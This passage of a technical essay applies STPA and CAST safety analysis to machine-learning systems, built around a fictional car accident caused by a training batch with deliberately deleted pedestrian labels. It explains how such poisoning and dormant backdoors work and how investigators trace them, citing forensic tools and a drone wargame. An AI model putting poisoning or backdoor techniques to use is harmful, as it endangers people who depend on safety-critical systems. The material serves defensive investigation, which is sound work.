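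The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record for each controller: its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions (UCAs) that occurred, the reasons in the context, and the flaws in its process model. For the carmaker, an investigator would record that the data manager was responsible for accepting only correctly labelled batches, accepted Batch 31, had a clean sample of 100 images, and believed the whole batch was good. An investigator who stopped at the acceptance might recommend replacing the data manager, but a successor with the same 100 images would probably accept the batch too.

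CAST tries to avoid blame because people who expect punishment report less. The official inquiry into Walkerton rejected the provincial government's argument that the utility and its manager were solely responsible. The manager had concealed test results, but the inquiry recommended changes to regulation, training and oversight. Investigators often find that somebody spotted the problem in time but never used the reporting channel. They usually recommend more training, although asking a few questions would often show that the channel was slow and awkward.

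After an attack, investigators still need to know why the carmaker's checks let the batch through, but they also have to find out who altered it, because the intruder may still have access. CAST organises evidence that somebody else has collected and is not designed to identify the intruder.

### Poisoning, error, changed conditions or a live attack?

When the physical cause is unclear, Leveson suggests using STPA to generate scenarios for investigators to test. *From Silos to Systems* describes how to trace a scenario back through the control structure to the data, the model or its use, and notes that several of these may be involved. The trace locates the weak control but does not show whether anybody exploited it on purpose.

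The car accident's investigators can distinguish between the main possibilities by running the approved weights on the car's recorded images and then searching the training data for the sign.

| Cause | Do the approved weights miss the pedestrian too? | Training images that show the sign | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned batch | Yes | People beside it have no label | The edit log shows an intruder using a labeller's account |
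| Labelling error | Yes | People beside it have no label | The edit log shows a faulty filter |
| Changed conditions | Yes | None, or very few | The sign design is newer than the dataset |
| Attack on the car's camera feed | Yes | Nothing unusual | Another camera at the scene recorded something different |
| Swapped weights | No | Nothing unusual | The car's file has the wrong fingerprint |

An investigator at the roadside cannot tell the first three causes apart without access to the training data. Even the edit log may not show which one it was, because a careful intruder could imitate an ordinary mistake.

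Causes can also combine, as in this accident, which required both the missing labels and the council's new blue sign. An investigator who learned about the sign first might record "changed conditions" and close the case. To test that explanation, investigators can edit the sign out of the recorded images, then replace it with another unfamiliar object. If the detector misses the pedestrian only beside the blue sign, the sign's novelty alone does not explain the failure.

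### Tracing a failure to the training data

Searching for the sign works because investigators can see it. They could not search the aircraft recordings for a faint vibration that nobody has noticed, but they can look for the training data without which the failure would not occur.

The most direct way to find the training data that caused a failure is to leave data out and retrain. Suppose exactly one of 100 batches is poisoned. The investigators train a new model without half of the batches and rerun the input that caused the failure. If the new model gives the right answer, the poisoned batch is among those they left out. They then divide the remaining suspect batches in half again, and seven rounds are enough because 2⁷ is 128. The search can go wrong if the attacker poisoned two batches and either one alone causes the failure. With one in each half, the failure persists and the investigators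 wrongly rule out the half they left out. The method requires up to seven full training runs, every batch intact, and the original code and settings.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) presents a method that needs less computation. It starts from one known misclassification and groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights. It then approximates removing a group by unlearning, which adjusts the existing model instead of training a new one. If the failure remains without a group, the method rules that group out, then divides the remaining examples and repeats. In tests on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of poisoning, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

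At those rates, it would find about 194 of the 200 altered images in Batch 31 and wrongly flag about three others. That is easily accurate enough to identify the supplier, but it may not be accurate enough to clean the dataset one image at a time, so the carmaker should discard the whole batch. The investigators also need the weights, the training data and an input that contains the trigger, which an airline would have only if the aircraft had recorded the sensor signals.

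Sometimes investigators cannot get access to the training data. *UTrace* (2024) addresses poisoning forensics for private collaborative learning, in which several organisations train a model together without showing one another their data, as hospitals might with patient records. An investigator in that setting could not open a suspect batch and look for missing labels, so even a correct accusation would be hard to confirm without the contributor's help.

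In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in a language model's training text that match parts of its answer word for word, usually within seconds. It needs an index of the full training text, which few developers publish. A match is weaker evidence than a removal test, because a passage can resemble the answer without having caused it. If a backdoor makes the model produce random gibberish, the tool may find no match.

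### Rollback, recall and notification

Once the carmaker knows which cars are affected, somebody has to act. A rollback reinstalls an earlier version of the model, a recall brings the cars in for repair, and a notification warns people so they can protect themselves or others. All three are control actions, so an analyst can write UCAs for them before anything goes wrong.

| Control action | Unsafe because it is missing | Unsafe because it is wrong, late or too short |
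|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The update manager does not order a rollback when cars are running a model trained on altered labels | The update manager orders a rollback to a version trained on the same labels |
| Recall | The carmaker does not recall affected cars that cannot receive remote updates | The carmaker ends the recall while affected cars are still on the road |
| Notification | The supplier does not tell its customers when it finds altered labels | The supplier tells them only after finishing its own investigation |

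Rolling back to the most recent earlier version may not remove the poison, because that version may contain it too. The carmaker can use its provenance records to find the last release that does not depend on Batch 31, which in the example is the previous year's detector. That detector must also work with the rest of the car. If the carmaker has since changed the camera software, the old weights may receive images in a form they were not trained on, and the rollback creates another unmatched change. Switching off automatic braking until a replacement is ready avoids this, but drivers then have to know that it is off.

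In Walkerton, notification failed at several points in a row. On 17 May 2000, the laboratory told the utility's manager that samples taken two days earlier contained *E. coli*. The manager told health officials that the water was fine. On 20 May, a utility employee anonymously reported the results to the environment ministry. On 21 May, without waiting for its own sample results, the local health unit advised people to boil their water. Only about half of the residents heard about the advice that day, and some were still drinking the water on 23 May.

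Leveson's redesign would send laboratory results directly to the ministry as well as to the utility, so that one frightened manager could not withhold them. False alarms do lasting damage, so Leveson recommends consulting several sources of information before issuing a warning. The health unit had to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the danger of waiting, and it was right not to wait for the laboratory because people were already ill.

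A carmaker could apply the same design by requiring suppliers to report altered labels to its safety team as well as to the data manager, who may be reluctant to admit accepting the batch. However, the supplier may have sold the same images to other carmakers, and the first carmaker cannot warn them because only the supplier knows who they are.

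## Does a linked analysis find more, and is it worth the cost?

In a proper test, two teams would analyse the same system, one treating development and operation separately and the other linking them, and a judge would count the causes each team found. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The closest thing to one is the comparison that accompanies DeepSTPA, the extension of STPA that adds control loops for development.

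### DeepSTPA against ordinary STPA

Qi and colleagues rated the two methods on emergency braking, using six attributes.

| Attribute | Ordinary STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine-learning model |
| Phase covered | Operation | Development and operation |
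| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Difficulty | Low | High |

These are qualitative judgments by the people who invented DeepSTPA, one of the two methods compared. They took the results for ordinary STPA from a 2021 comparison of hazard analysis methods by Sun, Li and Zio, who had studied a different braking system. They then tried DeepSTPA on a system trained by reinforcement learning, so both the method and the system changed.

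The argument behind the word "comprehensively" is that a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe control actions (UCAs), which is true almost by definition. A team that analysed development and operation separately would also find more UCAs, so the comparison supports analysing development but doesn't test whether linking the two helps. DeepSTPA also models the layers inside the neural network, and the ratings don't separate the benefit of that from the benefit of covering development. The published example gives causes and remedies only for a UCA inside the network, not for either of the two development UCAs.

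The "high" ratings for cost and difficulty are easier to believe, because Qi and colleagues had no reason to exaggerate them.

### The drone wargame

Facing an opponent tests an analysis harder than self-assessment does. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise at the Software Engineering Institute in which one operator supervises a swarm of drones guarding a base. A defending team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections. An attacking team, with incomplete knowledge of the design, planned its attacks using a modified version of the same method.

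The teams listed the same four losses and most of the same hazards, but the defenders overlooked that a drone could become uncontrollable. The attackers found 21 potential attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the defenders' system. Of the 21, the defenders had not anticipated 11 (52%), and 10 (48%) were at least partly successful.

It is hard to say whether 52% is a bad result, because no team defended the same drones with another method or with none. Both sides used a form of STPA-Sec, so the figure mainly suggests that a second team trying to attack the system will find a good deal that the first one missed. Some of the outcomes are also provisional. Walsh and colleagues note that one attack needs practical tests to show whether it works.

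The control diagram covers only the system in operation. It includes the computer vision model but not the people who trained it, and none of the attacks on the published list takes place during development, even though the same slides describe the risk of poisoned training data. The exercise therefore shows what STPA-Sec can do for a deployed system but does not test linking across phases. A future exercise could test this if the organisers let the attackers tamper with a supplier's data and gave the development structure to only one of two defending teams. They would have to shorten the timeline, because a backdoor can stay dormant for a long time.

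### If a poisoned model could do anything

A serious objection to linking at all is that an attacker who controls the training data can choose what the model learns, so any careless decision in development could lead to any unsafe action in operation. If every decision connects to every unsafe action, the trace doesn't help analysts decide where to look.

Suppose the analysts have written 40 development UCAs and 30 operational ones, which gives 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, these would take one person 200 hours, or five working weeks. But if the system contains five separate models and both sets of UCAs divide evenly among them, each model has 8 development UCAs and 6 operational ones. That gives 48 pairs per model and 240 in all, which would take 40 hours. In general, *m* development UCAs and *n* operational ones, divided evenly among *k* models, give *mn*/*k* pairs.

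The work in ordinary STPA grows more slowly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. That is sixteen scenarios per control action however large the system gets, so doubling the control actions doubles the work, although they call the growth potentially exponential. In a linked analysis, doubling both sides quadruples the pairs.

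The pruning works only if the models are separate. If one general-purpose model performs all five functions, none of the 1,200 pairs can be pruned. If the models are partly connected, only some can. Suppose the developers fine-tuned all five models from one downloaded base model, and 10 of the 40 development UCAs concern that base. Those 10 can affect all 30 operational UCAs, which makes 300 pairs. The other 30 still divide evenly among the five models and add 180 pairs, for a total of 480. Fine-tuning may not remove the connection through the base model, as *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) also notes. A shared labelling company can connect models in the same way, and it is much less likely to appear on a diagram.

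When one model does everything, analysts can instead prune pairs by asking what the model can affect. A poisoned pedestrian detector can miss people or detect people who aren't there, but it can't unlock the doors. If the developers remove permissions that a general-purpose model doesn't need, and this makes 12 of the 30 operational UCAs impossible, 720 pairs remain. Removing permissions is better than tidying the diagram because it makes the system safer as well as shortening the analysis.

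Intermediate hazards reduce the number of links here too, but the analysts need a separate hazard for each model, because a single hazard shared by all five models would again imply all 1,200 pairs.

The objection is largely right about a general-purpose model with many permissions, but fairly weak against a set of narrow models. Even where it is right, investigators can use the engineering records to find every system that depends on a bad batch, though they can no longer infer a particular cause from a particular failure.

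### The same batch under other methods

Analysts could also choose a cheaper method. The table applies three of them to Batch 31, the poisoned batch in the fictional car accident.

| Method | Where it starts | What it would show | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | The attacker's goal | Deleting labels and swapping the weights as alternative routes | The faulty filter, because nobody intended harm |
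| Bow-tie diagram | One unwanted event | Safeguards before and after the release of a bad model | Hidden behaviour that nobody suspects |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each component or step | Missing labels, and their effect on the detector | The combination of missing labels with tests that never show the sign |
| Linked STPA | Losses and hazards | The decisions that let the batch through, and what each manager believed | Any supplier that the analysts left off the diagram |

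Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) tried several ways of modelling threats alongside STPA-Sec and found that data-flow diagrams worked better than attack trees. Data-flow diagrams also suit training data. Attack trees may not be the best method to combine with STPA, although they are quick to draw when the analyst already knows the possible attacks.

A bow-tie diagram has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with controls on both sides. It suits a handover well. If the event is "the manufacturer releases a detector that ignores some pedestrians", the causes in development go on the left and the consequences on the road go on the right. But somebody has to think of that event first. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes the method as simple and relatively quick but prone to over-simplification, and says it often makes existing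 knowledge explicit instead of producing more. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used it this way in interviews, asking developers of AI agents to diagram a risk they had already tried to mitigate.

FMEA would probably catch the missing labels if the analyst counts labelling as a step, but its ranking can give a deadly hazard low priority. Analysts multiply scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then deal with the highest totals first. On scales from 1 to 5, a poisoned batch might score 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, because it is deadly and hard to detect but seems very unlikely. A dirty camera lens at 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 would come before it. STPA does not rank by likelihood, so the batch cannot lose priority for seeming unlikely.

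Some experimental evidence shows how the methods compare, though not for machine learning. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Fault trees are a reasonable stand-in for attack trees, which have the same structure.

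| Method | Recall of safety requirements | Coverage of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and produced nearly twice as many requirements. But the recall figures add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they are each method's share of everything the students wrote down, with duplicates counted separately. Nobody had a list of the requirements the students should have found. The coverage column is better evidence because repeating the same kind of requirement doesn't raise it. The students were beginners working on conventional systems, and none was looking for an attacker.

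A company with one narrow model and one data supplier could sensibly start with a bow-tie diagram. If it can't say who controls the causes on the left side, it has a good reason to draw the development structure.

### Can language models do the work?

With language models, writing out the analysis costs almost nothing. For the hiking-trail chatbot, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 1,159 hazards for 145 losses among 20 groups of stakeholders. This took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, but a person who spent one minute on each hazard would need more than 19 hours. Even after merging the hazards into 50, Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three. They report that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they warn against relying on the model to do all of it.

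The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is more systematic. Its software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of UCA, and the language model must either fill in the entry or explain why it does not apply. The same method would suit a linked analysis, since software could create an entry for each of the 240 pairs and the model could not skip any unnoticed.

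Five language models used this tool on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. Under identical settings, their averages ranged from 45 to 183 UCAs per system. All the study's experiments together cost only tens of dollars. But no safety engineers scored the results, so the longest lists may contain many more real dangers or just more text. Part of the difference in counts probably arises because each model drafts its own control structure before the software creates the blank entries. If a model leaves the labelling company out of that draft, the finished analysis has no entries for the company but still looks complete.

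For trace links, the most relevant test is by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o whether 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the *STPA Handbook* should be linked. It found every link in the handbook but also proposed extra ones. Between 50% and 100% of its links were correct, depending on the system. Extra links are the better error for a trace, because an analyst can delete them but may never notice a missing one. A few of the extra links looked like omissions in the handbook. However, GPT-4o may have trained on the handbook, which is public, and "radiation exposure leads to injury" is a much easier link to identify than one from a deleted label to a car's brakes.

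Their other results warrant more caution because the reviewers were generous. They judged 49 of 50 generated loss scenarios to be correct and useful, even though 22 of the 50 concerned hazards unrelated to the aircraft brakes under analysis, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. The model did not invent those hazards, since the prompt had listed them.

The order of work may matter more than the choice of model. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an engineer who starts from a machine's draft spends most of the time checking the draft and too little looking for problems it missed. In Siddique's illustration, which uses assumed values rather than measurements, an engineer who would find 85% of the problems alone finds only 68% after starting from the draft of a model that finds 65%. An engineer who works alone first, then asks the same model for gaps, reaches 90%.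 By Siddique's own formula, starting from the draft does no harm once the model alone finds about 84% of the problems (the paper gives 74%, which appears to be a slip). Newer models may reach that level on familiar systems, but nobody can check this without a complete list of the problems.

An experiment on a related task supports the same conclusion. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices searched requirements documents for signs of poor wording. Those who used ChatGPT were not significantly faster, and they detected the problems less accurately.

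For a linked analysis, engineers should draw both control structures and write their own UCAs before they use a language model. The model can then go through the pairs, propose links and look for gaps with very little effort. Somebody still has to find out from the suppliers who labelled the recordings and whether anybody checked them, and using a model doesn't shorten the wait for their answers.
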